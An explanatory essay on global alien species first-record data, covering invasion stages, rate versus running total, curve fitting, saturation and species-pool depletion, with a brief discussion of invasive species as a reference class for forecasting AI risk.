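# The continuing rise in alien species records and what it implies for repeated AI releases

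## Alien species, first records and reference classes

Alien species are organisms that people have moved, on purpose or by accident, beyond their native range. A global database from 2017 holds 45,813 first records of 16,926 of these species settling in new regions, and the total shows no sign of levelling off.

In *No saturation in the accumulation of alien species worldwide*, Seebens, Blackburn and colleagues (2017) compiled first records of alien species and looked for a slowdown. A first record is the year in which someone first reported a species in a region, usually a country or a sizeable island. Ecologists follow the count because some alien species do great damage. In *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species*, Roy, Pauchard and colleagues (2023) rank these harmful species among the five main direct causes of change in nature, alongside climate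 change and pollution. Their summary comes from IPBES, the intergovernmental body that reviews biodiversity research for governments.

An AI system far more capable than any before it would have no track record, so some forecasters of AI risk have looked for a substitute among species that arrived in places where they had never lived. The quality of that substitute depends partly on how invasions work and on what people count as an invasion.

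### How a species gets into the database

Ecologists divide an invasion into four stages: transport, introduction, establishment and spread. The yellow-legged hornet, *Vespa velutina*, is native to an area from Nepal to south-eastern China. It went through all four stages in Europe in about a decade, and it also caused harm.

Transport was the easy part of the hornet's invasion of France. Hornet colonies raise young queens towards the end of the season, and these leave the nest, mate and then lie dormant on stored fat for four to eight months, long enough for a sea voyage. A port inspector will probably miss a motionless insect in a crevice. In the usual account, given by Otis, Taylor and Mattila (2023) in *Invasion potential of hornets*, a single queen that had mated with several males reached south-western France in a shipment of Chinese pottery in or before 2004. *Viruses in the Invasive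 Hornet Vespa velutina* describes one or a few queens arriving by boat with bonsai pots.

Introduction means the species is loose in the new region. Observers first saw the hornet near Agen, France, in 2004, and identifying it took another year.

At that stage the hornet could still have died out. A colony lasts one season, so the population survives only if enough young queens live through each winter and found nests in spring. A single French colony can raise up to 350 young queens between September and November, according to *Managing incursions of Vespa velutina nigrithorax in the UK*. That was enough for the population to persist, even though it was inbred because it descended from one or a few founders. A species is established once it forms a self-sustaining population in the wild in its new region.

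The hornet then spread through France at roughly 78 kilometres a year. It crossed into Spain in 2010 and turned up in both Portugal and Belgium the following year. Italy had it by 2012, and Germany two years after that. The hornet hunts honey bees intensively, along with flies, bumble bees and other wasps, so beekeepers lose bees and wild plants may lose pollinators. *Activated Charcoal*, a paper on ways of destroying the nests, reports the hornet on four continents and in New Zealand.

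The hornet qualifies for the database at the third stage, establishment, because Seebens, Blackburn and their co-workers excluded casual species, which appear in a region without forming a lasting population. The recorded date is the year of the first sighting, so the French entry would be dated 2004, although nobody could have known then that the hornet would last. Spain, Portugal and the other countries it settled each get their own entry, even where the hornet flew in from one of the others. The database therefore has more records than species, and the average species has a first record in 2.7 regions.

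Otis and colleagues list 32 cases of a hornet species found at large outside its native range, leaving out those that border inspectors caught and destroyed. In nine of the cases the hornets established a population. In the other 23 they had not, although the hornets in one of these cases, in Chile, may have done so since. *Evolutionary dynamics of tree invasions* summarises the framework that many biologists use for such failures. A species has to get past geographic barriers, then captivity or cultivation, then survive, reproduce and disperse in an unfamiliar environment, and it can fail at any stage. The database includes only the species that succeed. Nobody knows how many queens crossed an ocean and died unseen, so nine out of 32 overstates the chance that any one arriving queen founds a population.

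### Which species count as invasive

IPBES defines an invasive species as an established alien species that spreads and does harm. *Biological invasions*, a global review by Seebens, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), adopts this definition and notes that neither spread nor harm has an agreed threshold. Some biologists leave harm out of the definition. *The role of life history traits in mammalian invasion success*, for example, calls a species invasive if its range grows dramatically after it establishes, regardless of its effect on other species. Estimates of the share of species that become invasive can therefore vary with the definition used.

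Under the IPBES definition, a fairly small share of established alien species are invasive. Roy and colleagues count more than 37,000 established alien species worldwide and find evidence of harm for more than 3,500, or about one in ten. The share ranges from 6 per cent of alien plants to 22 per cent of alien invertebrates. The true share could be higher, because researchers have never looked for harm from many of these species and some begin to spread only long after they arrive. The lists of established species are also incomplete, and the true share could be lower if the missing species are mostly inconspicuous and harmless.

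The figure of 37,000 is much larger than the 16,926 species in the 2017 analysis because a species needs a usable date to count as a first record, and many lists of alien species give none. *A global dataset of native and alien distributions of alien species* (Gómez-Suárez, Laeseke and Seebens, 2025), the newest compilation, covers 39,700 species. The increase from 16,926 to 39,700 comes largely from merging more lists, so it does not measure how many species arrived between the two publications.

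The date of a first record also depends on when someone noticed the species. *Global Alien Species First Record Database* (Seebens, 2016) warns users that the year of first observation often differs from the year of introduction, a gap known as the recording lag. Even a short lag can put a first record in the wrong year. *Ten years of invasion* (Roy and Brown, 2015) describes how this happened with the harlequin ladybird, an Asian species that growers released in continental Europe to eat aphids. Its first British record was in Essex in 2004, but two sightings from 2003 were reported later, which moved the first record back a year.

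### The rate and the running total

Two numbers come out of a list of first records, and much of the argument about alien species turns on keeping them apart. The first-record rate is the number of new first records in a year, or in five years. The running total is the sum of all first records so far. Suppose that a country starts keeping a list and that, over five decades, it fills up like this (the figures are invented):

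| Decade | New first records | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 140 | 240 |
| 3 | 110 | 350 |
| 4 | 70 | 420 |
| 5 | 40 | 460 |

The rate of new records peaks in the second decade and then drops by more than two thirds. The total rises in every decade and nearly doubles while the rate is falling. In decade five, a newspaper could truthfully report that the country has more alien species on its list than ever before, while a border agency could report that new records are at their lowest since the list began. The total levels off only when the rate falls to about zero.

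Mammals have roughly followed this pattern. Their running total has kept rising, but the rate of new records peaked around 1950, according to the 2025 review. The 2017 database still has 19 first records of mammals for 1996 to 2000, so the rate had not fallen to zero by the end of the century. Seebens and colleagues note that most fluctuations in the rate are nearly impossible to see in a graph of running totals, although that is the usual way to plot the data.

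In the 2017 analysis, the running total of alien species records shows no sign of levelling off in any group of organisms. The stronger finding, that the rate of new records has been rising, holds for most groups, but mammals are among the exceptions. Someone who cares about future harm needs to know which finding a claim rests on, because a total that grows slowly and one that accelerates lead to quite different futures.

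### Borrowing a number from ecology

A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate the chance of a new one. In the standard example, a car insurer estimates a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, perhaps those in the same city, and narrows the set by age or type of car if it has the information. The price depends somewhat on which set the insurer chooses.

The method appeals to forecasters because it restrains intuition. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) relies on research suggesting that people forecast better when they start with how often something has happened in similar cases and then adjust for the particulars. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities.) People are also bad at judging probabilities close to zero, and one in a hundred can feel much the same as one in ten thousand.

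There are no obvious cases similar to AI that surpasses humans. Freitas-Groff therefore tries several loose comparisons, including earlier inventions, faulty consumer products and the arrival of species with abilities that their neighbours lacked. The last group includes invasive species, because they suddenly bring new capabilities into an ecosystem. One figure Freitas-Groff borrows is that each predatory mammal introduced to an island raises a given bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points.

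The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that no set of past events can supply a probability of human extinction through AI, because nothing in the record is similar enough. A reference class is useful only to the extent that the process that produced the old cases resembles the one that will produce the new case. Coin tosses meet this condition easily, and car accidents meet it well enough for an insurer. Freitas-Groff replies to objections of this kind that a reference class should be a starting point that can be adjusted, and that some classes are plainly more plausible than others. The objection seems strong against a precise probability of extinction, which has no human precedent, but it is weaker against estimates for lesser harms that have occurred many times. The essay concedes that uniqueness is a matter of degree.

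Even someone who accepts invasive species as a reference class for AI releases has to decide where in the invasion to start counting. Among established species, about one in ten is known to do harm. Among all the species that people have ever carried across a border, the fraction must be lower, but nobody can calculate it because most of the failures left no trace. Among species already known to be invasive, all do harm by definition. A forecaster who uses "invasive species" to put a percentage on AI risk has picked one of these starting points, perhaps without noticing, and has also decided which stage of an invasion a newly released AI system resembles.

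Another choice is the time period. Freitas-Groff gives separate estimates of the risk over ten years, over fifty years and over the whole lifetime of a single event, and expects them to rise in that order. In places the estimates don't follow this order, because it is hard to say what counts as one event.

As far as anyone can tell, the hornet population now covering much of western Europe came from a single trial, one queen in one shipment of pottery. But other queens were travelling too. United States inspectors intercepted about two dozen hornets of various species between 2010 and 2018, and Otis and colleagues think the flow of arrivals is probably low but unrelenting. Even if each queen has a low chance of founding a population, a beekeeper can't judge the risk without knowing how many more are on their way.

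Whether to count one arrival or many is even less clear for AI. If we think of superhuman AI as arriving once, a risk per event is the right kind of number to borrow. If we think of many developers releasing a growing number of systems year after year, a figure for one arrival leaves out how fast new arrivals keep coming, which is what the first-record database measures. So the first question about any probability carried over from ecology to AI is whether it describes one trial or a long series of them.

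## The Alien Species First Records Database and what it shows

The Alien Species First Records Database, which Hanno Seebens and 44 co-authors assembled for their 2017 paper, is the closest thing to a worldwide measure of how fast alien species are appearing in new places. It combines other people's lists, so its trends depend partly on how the team handled lists that overlapped, conflicted or gave no exact year.

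### Building the database

Seebens and colleagues drew on online databases, journal articles, reports, books and personal collections. The largest online database, DAISIE, an inventory of alien species in Europe, supplied 8,721 records, while a few sources supplied one each. Different lists often use different scientific names for the same organism, so the team matched names against global checklists to avoid counting a species twice. Where several sources reported the same species in the same region, the team kept only the first record and preferred large standardised databases and peer-reviewed papers.

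Dates needed more judgement. The team had a single year for 87 per cent of the records. For some of the others it had a range, such as 1940–1950 or "1940s", and it picked a random year within the range. Using the midpoint would have put every species from "the 1940s" into the same year and created a spike around 1945 unrelated to arrivals. Gómez-Suárez and colleagues do use midpoints in SInAS, their larger compilation of alien species lists, so yearly rates computed from it may show such spikes. The 2017 team discarded ranges longer than 20 years, such as "first half of nineteenth century". Where it knew only that a species had arrived before 1980, it entered 1980, roughly the latest possible date. These choices make the figures for single years less precise but matter much less for trends over decades.

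At that point the database held 55,099 first records of 19,031 species. The team then removed species that the original sources classed as casual, and dropped all records from before 1500 because the early data are so sparse. These two cuts removed about one record in six, leaving 45,813 records of 16,926 species.

The records come from 282 non-overlapping regions, most of them countries. An island that belongs to a mainland country counts separately if it has a different climate or a different set of native species, or if its records are unusually good. Hawaii and Corsica, for example, count separately from the United States and France.

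How the database divides the world into regions affects the count. A species that spreads through Europe can add a first record for every country it enters, while one that spreads across the mainland United States adds only one. When Seebens and colleagues compared continents, they avoided this problem by counting only the first record of each species on each continent.

Outsiders can check only part of the work. The yearly totals for each group and continent are public. Senckenberg, the Frankfurt research institute behind the database, released a species-by-species file with the paper, but the file held only about 77 per cent of the full database because some of the data were not publicly accessible.

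### What 585 records a year means

The database has an average of 7.7 first records a year between 1500 and 1800. The rate then rose through the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, slowing only during the two world wars, and peaked at 585 in 1996. The years from 1970 to 2014 account for 37 per cent of all records but less than a tenth of the time since 1500.

Seebens and colleagues regard these rates as underestimates because the database doesn't cover every alien species in every region. They also stopped their trend analysis at the year 2000. Recording lags make the latest years look emptier than they really were, so records would drop after 2000 even if arrivals hadn't slowed. The peak in 1996 therefore doesn't show that arrivals began to slow then.

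The 585 are also easy to misread as a count of species. When the paper came out, iDiv (2017), a German biodiversity research centre that took part in the study, announced that "585 new species were recorded within one year", or more than 1.5 new alien species per day. But a first record pairs one species with one region, so the yellow-legged hornet alone would account for six first records between 2004 and 2014.

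Fewer of the records count as new under a stricter definition. Only 56 per cent are the first record of a species on a continent. The rest are cases like the hornet in Germany, where the species was already established elsewhere on the continent. *Global rise in emerging alien species results from increased accessibility*, a follow-up by Seebens and his co-workers, uses a revised database of 45,984 first records of 16,019 species. It found that only a quarter of the first records from 2000 to 2005 were of emerging alien species, meaning species that nobody had previously recorded as alien anywhere. If the share was the same in the peak year of 1996, that year's 585 records included roughly 150 emerging alien species and more than 400 records of species already established as aliens elsewhere.

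That share was higher in the past. The follow-up covers 16,019 species, and each can be new to the world's lists only once, so 16,019 of its records, or a little over a third, are of species new to those lists.

A country worried about damage has reason to care about both kinds of record, since a species can do harm whether or not it has invaded anywhere before. The two kinds differ in what anyone can know beforehand. For about three quarters of the new records at the start of this century, a border agency could in principle have looked up what the species had done elsewhere, but the other quarter involved species with no earlier invasion to look up.

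### Fitting curves to the rate

Seebens and colleagues fitted five curves to the first-record rate of each group of organisms. In the formulas, *y* is the rate, *x* is time, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants estimated from the data.

| Curve | Formula | What the rate does |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | *y* = *a* + *bx* | Changes by the same amount each year |
| Exponential | *y* = *a*e^(*bx*) | Grows by the same percentage each year |
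| Saturating | *y* = *a*(1 − e^(−*bx*)) | Rises fast at first, then levels off at *a* |
| Sigmoidal | *y* = *a**x*^*b* / (*x*^*b* + *c*^*b*) | Starts slowly, climbs steeply, levels off at *a* |
| Hump-shaped | Weibull distribution | Rises to a peak, then falls |

The "saturating" curve describes the rate of new records, not the running total. Of the five curves, only the hump-shaped one brings the rate back towards zero, so the total keeps climbing under the other four.

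Choosing among the curves by closeness of fit alone would favour the flexible ones, since a curve with more constants can bend itself around more of the data, including the noise. The team instead used Akaike's Information Criterion, or AIC, which penalises flexibility:

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of constants the procedure estimates, and *L* is the likelihood, meaning how probable the observed data would be if the fitted curve were correct. The procedure selects the curve with the lowest AIC. The sigmoidal curve has three constants and the exponential curve has two. The extra constant adds 2 to the sigmoidal curve's AIC, so the procedure prefers that curve only if it raises ln *L* by more than 1.

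That is a fairly low bar. Suppose that a group has one total for each five-year period from 1800 to 2000, or forty data points, and that the points are normally distributed around the curve. The sigmoidal curve then beats the exponential one if it reduces the sum of the squared errors by about 5 per cent. Two curves that look much alike could differ by that much, yet give very different forecasts when extended.

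AIC also compares only the curves it is given, so the top-ranked curve may still fit badly, and a good fit up to 2000 is weak evidence about 2030. A few points at the end of a series can decide the ranking, too. When the team fitted the same five curves to data for separate continents, the hump-shaped curve ranked first in 10 of 30 series, in many cases because of a few low values in the last years that late reporting could easily explain. The team did not accept these as real declines, which seems right, but it means that the choice of curve depends partly on its judgement.

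### Three patterns

The team predicted that rates would fall among mammals, birds and vascular plants (the large group that includes trees, grasses, flowers and ferns), because people have often introduced these on purpose and have since become more aware of the damage and tightened their border rules. It predicted steep increases among invertebrates and algae, which mostly travel by accident. The results matched the second prediction well but the first only in part.

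First-record rates for algae, insects, crustaceans, molluscs and other invertebrates follow the exponential curve. They rose slowly until about 1950 and then sharply, broadly in step with the value of imported goods. Birds and reptiles show a similar pattern, though the team had predicted the opposite for birds.

If the rate of new records doubles every thirty years, for example, then about half of all records ever made will date from the most recent thirty years, however long the growth has continued. Steady exponential growth can therefore explain why a large share of records are recent, without any special event in recent decades.

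First-record rates for mammals and fishes follow the hump-shaped curve, rising until around 1950 and then declining, although the database still has 104 first records of fishes for 1996 to 2000. In Europe, however, the rate for fishes rose continuously, perhaps partly because species from the Red Sea keep entering the Mediterranean through the Suez Canal.

The rate of first records for vascular plants follows the sigmoidal curve. It climbed steeply in the nineteenth century, during the European settlement of North America and Oceania, and has stayed high since, although the team had expected it to fall.

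Plants complicate the usual summary of the 2017 paper, that rates are still rising in every group except mammals and fishes. A sigmoidal curve never turns downwards, so strictly the rate of plant records is still rising. But a rate that has reached a plateau adds species at a roughly constant pace, unlike the rate for insects. Plants are also by far the largest group. If their plateau is real, most of the recent acceleration in the overall rate must come from other groups, chiefly those that travel by accident.

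Czech botanists, who regularly update their national list, counted 1,378 alien plants in 2002 and 1,576 in 2022. That is an average increase of about ten a year, but two totals can't show whether the pace was rising, falling or flat.

The overall rise is more consistent across different breakdowns of the data than the patterns for particular groups. It appears on both islands and mainlands and, somewhat less clearly, in the count of first records on each continent. The continental count matters because it leaves out species that merely spread to a neighbouring country. Within a group, the team found no consistent trend across continents and could not explain most of the differences.

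### The 2025 assessment and the case of fishes

For their 2025 assessment, Seebens and colleagues used a much larger compilation, version 2.5 of SInAS (standardisation and integration of alien species data). They ran seven databases through a published computer workflow that harmonises names, places and dates and removes duplicates. Five of the databases cover one kind of organism each: vascular plants, birds, mammals, amphibians and reptiles, and larger fungi. The other two are a global register of introduced and invasive species and the First Records Database itself. Together, the seven draw on more than 4,000 separate sources.

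The resulting list has 37,591 established alien species with 175,980 occurrences in 264 regions, again counting one species in one region as one occurrence. Each species occurs in 4.7 regions on average, compared with 2.7 in the 2017 data, probably largely because an occurrence can be listed without a year. SInAS is therefore better for counting alien species, but the First Records Database is better for measuring how fast they have accumulated.

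The table sets the species counts beside the trends from both studies.

| Group | Established alien species (2025) | First-record rate up to 2000 (2017 study) | First-record rate (2025 assessment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vascular plants | 13,081–18,543 | Steep rise in the nineteenth century, then a high plateau | Rising |
| Insects | 6,795 | Slow rise, steep after 1950 | Rising |
| Fishes | 1,451 | Peak around 1950, then a fall | Rising |
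| Molluscs | 826 | Slow rise, steep after 1950 | Rising |
| Crustaceans | 813 | Slow rise, steep after 1950 | Rising |
| Birds | 495–877 | Similar to insects | Rising |
| Mammals | 197–368 | Peak around 1950, then a fall | Falling since about 1950 |

Three of the counts are ranges because the specialist databases and the full compilation use different criteria for including a species. For example, the number of established alien bird species is 495 under one set of criteria and 877 under the other. Seebens and colleagues advise caution with all the absolute numbers and treat them mostly as minimums, because researchers have surveyed some regions and kinds of organism far more thoroughly than others.

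The two studies give different trends for fishes. In the 2017 study, the rate of new fish records had been falling for half a century, while in the 2025 assessment, rates rise continuously in every group except mammals.

Another paper from August 2025 supports the older result. In *A Global Account of Established Non‐Native Fish Species*, Haubrock, Novello and colleagues (2025) counted 1,535 such species in 193 countries and used version 3.1 of the First Records Database to date each species' first record on each continent. The total kept growing, but the number of new records a year had been declining for decades. They had dates for only 1,258 of 2,368 species-continent pairs (53 per cent), and they could not tell whether the decline reflects fewer introductions, better rules (such as the European Union's restrictions on introducing fish for aquaculture) or delays in reporting.

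Different methods may explain part of the disagreement. The 2017 finding comes from a curve fitted to worldwide first records by country, ending in 2000. For the 2025 assessment, Seebens and colleagues drew smoothed trend lines for large world regions, and rates can rise in one region while falling in another. In the 2017 data, the rate for fishes was rising in Europe but falling worldwide. The 2025 assessment also includes an exception to its own summary, since introductions of freshwater fish to South Africa fell significantly after the 1950s, probably because of new legislation.

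The claim that first records are still rising in "every group except mammals" looks too strong. Fishes are probably also an exception, though the two analyses that found a decline for fishes used versions of the same database and so share its gaps.

### Newer releases

The First Records Database has kept growing since 2017. Version 2, the *Alien Species First Records Database* (2021), added more than 14,000 first records, but its files were restricted. The 2026 release, *FirstRecords* version 4.0, has a public main file that lists each species, the place, its status there and the year of the first record. In a paper still under review, Truong Renard and Seebens explain how they pick a year at random where a source gives a range, handle records they have no permission to share, and assign a level of confidence to each record. Anyone could use those confidence levels to rerun the 2017 curve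 fits on only the better-documented records and test whether the three patterns depend on weak entries.

Version 3.1.1 of SInAS, which Gómez-Suárez and colleagues described in December 2025, contains 427,956 records in 289 locations. A January 2026 update, *SInAS* (2026), corrected the map file but did not change the records. Only 82,817 of the records, about 19 per cent, have a year of introduction, partly because more than half describe where a species is native and so have no year of introduction. Among the records of species outside their native range, a little under half have a year. Anyone estimating a worldwide trend in first records therefore has to assume that the dated records are representative of the rest.

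### The IPBES figures

Journalists and policymakers usually see these data through two numbers from the 2023 IPBES summary. Roy and colleagues report more than 37,000 established alien species and approximately 200 new ones a year, and they label both figures "well established". The 37,000 figure is based on a chapter of the IPBES report that Seebens led, and the 2025 assessment is an updated version of that chapter, so the figure is not independent support for the SInAS count.

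The figure of 200 new alien species a year is compatible with the peak of 585 first records a year if the 200 counts each species once for the whole world. Emerging alien species, those not previously recorded as alien anywhere, made up a quarter of first records in the early 2000s, and a quarter of 585 is about 150. Neither figure directly gives the number of new alien species a typical country should expect, because the 200 leaves out every species that has already settled somewhere else and the 585 is a sum over 282 regions.

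In the IPBES summary, Roy and colleagues also state that 37 per cent of all known alien species have been reported since 1970. In the 2017 paper, 37 per cent is the share of first records that date from 1970 to 2014, and these include repeat appearances of the same species in new regions. The two shares could match by chance, but it is at least as likely that "records" was changed to "species" at some point, so the statement about records is safer to repeat.

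## What saturation would look like

"No saturation" in alien species can mean that their total number has not levelled off, that the rate of new records is still rising, or that ecosystems still have room for more species. The 2017 data support the first claim for every group of organisms and the second for most. The data can't show whether ecosystems have room, because the database covers species that arrive and settle but not native species that die out.

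The total number of alien species can keep rising even when the rate of new records is constant. Vascular plants account for a little over half of all first records, and their rate has been high but roughly flat since the nineteenth century. A country that gains 20 alien plants every year will gain 1,000 in fifty years.

### Why the total might level off

The supply of new species could run out. The candidate species pool is all the species that could still become alien in a region, excluding those that nobody would transport and those that couldn't survive there. If ships and planes have delivered most of these species, new ones become rare however busy the ports are. The 2025 assessment by Seebens and colleagues lists a small pool as one likely reason why the rate of mammal records has fallen since about 1950, along with stricter trade rules and mammals being easier to spot than smaller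 organisms.

The receiving region could also fill up, so that newcomers either fail or push out species that are already there.

Finally, trade could bring diminishing returns. For the 2017 paper, Seebens and colleagues compared each country's first-record rate with the value of its imports and fitted a curve that flattens at high values:

*R* = *R*max × *M* / (*K* + *M*)

Here *R* is the first-record rate, *M* is the yearly value of imports, *R*max is the highest rate the curve allows, and *K* is the import value at which the rate reaches half its maximum. A country that imports three times *K* has reached three quarters of the maximum rate, and tripling its imports again to nine times *K* raises the rate only to nine tenths. The rate flattened for algae, insects and molluscs but not for vascular plants, mammals, fishes or crustaceans.

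Even where this curve fits, it limits only the rate, so a country at its maximum would still add *R*max records every year and its total would keep growing. Diminishing returns may also occur partly because the pool of species yet to invade is shrinking. *Predicting invasions from finite species pools*, a conference abstract about bark beetles reaching North America, uses the frequency of each species in port inspections to estimate how common it is in cargo. A few species are very common and most are rare. The common ones probably invade first, and the rare ones are likely to follow only when import volumes are very high.

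### Whether ecosystems are full

Stohlgren, Barnett and colleagues (2008, *The myth of plant species saturation*) call a flora saturated if competition or other interactions with resident species keep new species from establishing, or if local extinctions cancel out the arrivals. By either test, floras in the United States are not saturated. Across states, regions and the whole country, new alien plants outnumber the plants that have disappeared by roughly 24 to 1. In the Pacific Northwest, the counties with the most native species have become increasingly invaded over the past century, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a rich native flora leaves no room for new species. Stohlgren and colleagues acknowledge that some of that increase may come from better reporting.

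The ecologist Harrison published a critical reply. According to *Rejoinder to Harrison (2008)*, by Stohlgren, Flather and colleagues (2008), both sides accept that alien plants have caused few native plant extinctions at the scale of counties and states, but they disagree about how far this conclusion extends to other scales. Scale matters because a plant that disappears from one meadow may survive in the next valley, so a county can keep all its native species while many of its meadows lose some.

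*Species Invasions and Extinction* (Sax and Gaines, 2008) reports that oceanic islands have almost exactly as many established alien plant species as native ones. It also notes that competition from alien plants has caused few native plant extinctions there, whereas alien predators have wiped out many native animals. The number of alien plants has grown almost in a straight line on many islands, so the one-to-one match may simply reflect when the species were counted, rather than a ceiling at twice the native number.

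An island saturated with plant species could behave in two ways. Under colonisation-based saturation, the resident plants keep newcomers out, so first records dwindle and the natives are fairly safe. Under extinction-based saturation, newcomers keep settling and a similar number of resident species die out. First records can't reveal this second kind, because they would keep accumulating at the same pace while the native flora shrank.

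Alejandro Selkirk, an island in the Pacific west of Chile, may be a case of extinction-based saturation. The Swedish botanist Carl Skottsberg surveyed plots there in 1917, and *Strong indication of an extinction-based saturation* (Greimler, Schulze and colleagues, 2018) compares his results with those of a 2011 survey. The number of plant species recorded hardly changed, from 103 to 101, but alien plants had become much more common and plants that grow only in its island group had declined. Skottsberg had found each of the three local species of *Dendroseris*, a genus that exists nowhere else, more than once. The later survey found none of them, and botanists know of only one or two living plants of two of the species.

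The title's "strong indication" seems slightly overstated. Goats have grazed the island since the late sixteenth century and numbered between 1,200 and 2,000 in 2011, so the decline may have had more to do with goats than with a lack of room. The team also left out grassland because Skottsberg had sampled only two grassland plots. Grassland on this island is rich in alien plants, so the flat total may not hold for the whole island.

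Fish in lakes around the Alps are evidence against saturation. *Recent and Rapid Assembly of an Island Species–Area Relationship Threatened by Human Disturbance* (Jardim de Queiroz, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) covers 79 lakes that formed after the last ice age. Larger lakes have more native fish species, but the best-fitting curve levels off at about 34. When the team added introduced species, a curve with no ceiling fitted best, even after subtracting the species that had died out. Lake Maggiore alone has 17 introduced species, while no lake has lost more than four. The natural ceiling therefore probably reflected how few species could reach the lakes and evolve there, and had little to do with how many could live in them. The evidence for a natural ceiling is not especially firm, though, since it disappeared when the team left out the lakes of the Rhine basin.

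The main reply to all such evidence is that extinctions can lag far behind the arrivals that cause them. Biologists call the losses still to come an extinction debt. The *Dendroseris* plants show how, since a species with two living individuals still counts as present. *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions* warns that a debt caused by alien plants could take several hundred years to show. *Plant invasions and extinction debts* (2013) concludes that in many parts of the world too little time has passed to see the full effect on native species.

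This objection weakens the 24-to-1 ratio as evidence, because recent arrivals have had little time to cause extinctions, but it doesn't show that they eventually will. Seebens and colleagues expect regions to end up with more species than before but fewer native ones.

### How a pool runs down

A simple calculation shows what depletion would look like in the records. Suppose that a pool starts with *N* species, that each introduction brings one of them at random, and that every species is equally likely to be picked. Any given species has a chance of 1 − 1/*N* of being missed by one introduction. Its chance of being missed by all of *n* introductions is (1 − 1/*N*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*n*/*N*) when *N* is large. The expected number of different species that have arrived is therefore about

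*N*(1 − e^(−*n*/*N*))

The table gives the result for three pools.

| Introductions so far | Pool of 1,000 species | Pool of 10,000 species | Pool of 100,000 species |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 952 | 995 |
| 3,000 | 950 | 2,592 | 2,955 |

After 100 introductions the three pools look almost the same. After 3,000, the smallest is nearly exhausted, while the largest has produced an almost straight line. A pool of a million species would have produced about 2,996 species, only about forty more than a pool of 100,000, and real records are far too noisy to show that difference. A total that hasn't levelled off shows that the pool is large compared with the number of introductions so far, but it gives little information about where the total will level off.

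A rising rate isn't much more informative if introductions are speeding up. Suppose the pool is again 1,000 species, and that introductions start at 10 in the first decade and double every decade. The number of new species per decade rises until the seventh, when about 252 arrive. By the start of that decade, 47 per cent of the pool has already arrived. The eighth decade brings about 203 new species and the ninth about 72. An observer at the end of the seventh decade would have seen seventy years of rising rates, although the growth would have slowed, and might well have missed that nearly three quarters of the pool had arrived.

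The opposite mistake, inferring far too low a ceiling from a bend in the curve, is also possible because real species are not equally likely to travel. Suppose that 100 common species make up 90 per cent of the introductions from the pool of 1,000, and that 900 rare ones share the rest. About 69 species have arrived after 100 introductions, 195 after 1,000 and 355 after 3,000. The curve bends early and sharply because most of the common species soon arrive, but nearly two thirds of the pool is still missing after 3,000 introductions.

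### The 2017 simulation

For the 2017 paper, Seebens and colleagues ran a fuller version of this exercise as a computer simulation. It used neutral theory, which treats all individuals as alike whatever their species, so a common species travels more often only because it has more individuals. They created nine imaginary mainland communities of 100 to 100,000 species each, with a few common species and many rare ones making up the majority. At each step, the program either did nothing or moved one propagule (an individual, seed or other unit that could start a population) from the mainland to an island. In the main version, the chance of a move grew exponentially over time. Other versions kept it constant, increased it linearly, or tied it to world imports or the number of new botanic gardens.

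The team tried two rules for establishment. The first required a single propagule. The second required more than ten within 1,000 steps, to account for the Allee effect, the tendency of very small populations to die out, for example because individuals can't find mates.

The size of the mainland pool strongly affected when the island's total levelled off. Requiring a minimum number of arrivals per species delayed the build-up but did not change the overall pattern. The delay was greatest for the largest pool, because arrivals were spread across so many species that few reached the minimum in time.

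The simulation assumes that its island never fills up, so it can't be used to test whether real islands do, and any levelling off in the model is due only to depletion of the species pool. Seebens and colleagues admit that this may be a strong assumption and defend it with field studies, including the one by Stohlgren and colleagues. They conclude that the future path depends on the size of the pool and on how the chance of introduction changes, and that nobody can work out either for the whole world from first principles. The remaining option is to extrapolate past trends, which they describe as highly uncertain.

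### Where the new species come from

The share of introductions that bring a new species is a better guide to the size of the pool than the shape of the cumulative total. In the simple calculation, the chance that the next introduction brings a new species is e^(−*n*/*N*) after *n* introductions from a pool of *N* species. After 3,000 introductions, that chance is 5 per cent for a pool of 1,000 and 97 per cent for a pool of 100,000, although the total numbers of species introduced differ only by a factor of about three.

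Seebens and colleagues applied this idea to the whole world in *Global rise in emerging alien species results from increased accessibility of new source pools* (2018), the follow-up to the 2017 paper. Emerging alien species, those never before recorded as alien anywhere, made up a quarter of all first records in 2000 to 2005, but the share varied widely between groups. It was about half for molluscs, a third for crustaceans and vascular plants, a quarter for fishes, mammals and insects, and only one in sixteen for birds. Most of the bird records came from species that were already established as aliens somewhere and were turning up in more places.

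If the pool is fixed, the share should fall, and fall faster as introductions speed up. It fell only moderately in most groups. For vascular plants, mammals and fishes, it stayed roughly constant over the last 150 years, while the number of records grew enormously.

To explain this, the team built a model that draws species at random from a pool, with repeats allowed. Each year it draws as many species as there were first records in that year. The team then chose the pool size that brought the simulated number of emerging alien species closest to the real one. A pool of constant size reproduced the general decline in the share but missed the levelling off for plants and mammals. Letting the pool change over time gave a much better match, and the best-fitting pools grew, particularly in the twentieth century.

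Seebens and colleagues take this to mean that trade kept opening up new source regions, whose species replaced those used up in the old ones. Birds are their clearest example. Up to 1903, people mostly introduced birds from Europe and its colonies, but introductions between 1983 and 2000 came mainly through the pet trade and involved species native to areas near its hubs.

In the simple calculation, after 3,000 introductions from a pool of 1,000 species, another 1,000 from the same pool would add about 31 new species, while 1,000 from an untouched pool of equal size would add about 632. A total that had nearly levelled off could therefore start climbing again within a few years of a new trade route opening, even if total trade did not increase.

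However, nobody has counted the pool, so its growth is an inference. The model describes the pool's history with six adjustable numbers, which makes it flexible enough to fit changes that have other causes. For instance, more species might be establishing because people have degraded more land, and the model would probably show this as a larger pool too. The team found that changes in land use helped to predict first records, but the effect was not consistent across groups. The team also estimates that between 1 and 16 per cent of the world's species could become alien, depending on the group, but calls this estimate rough.

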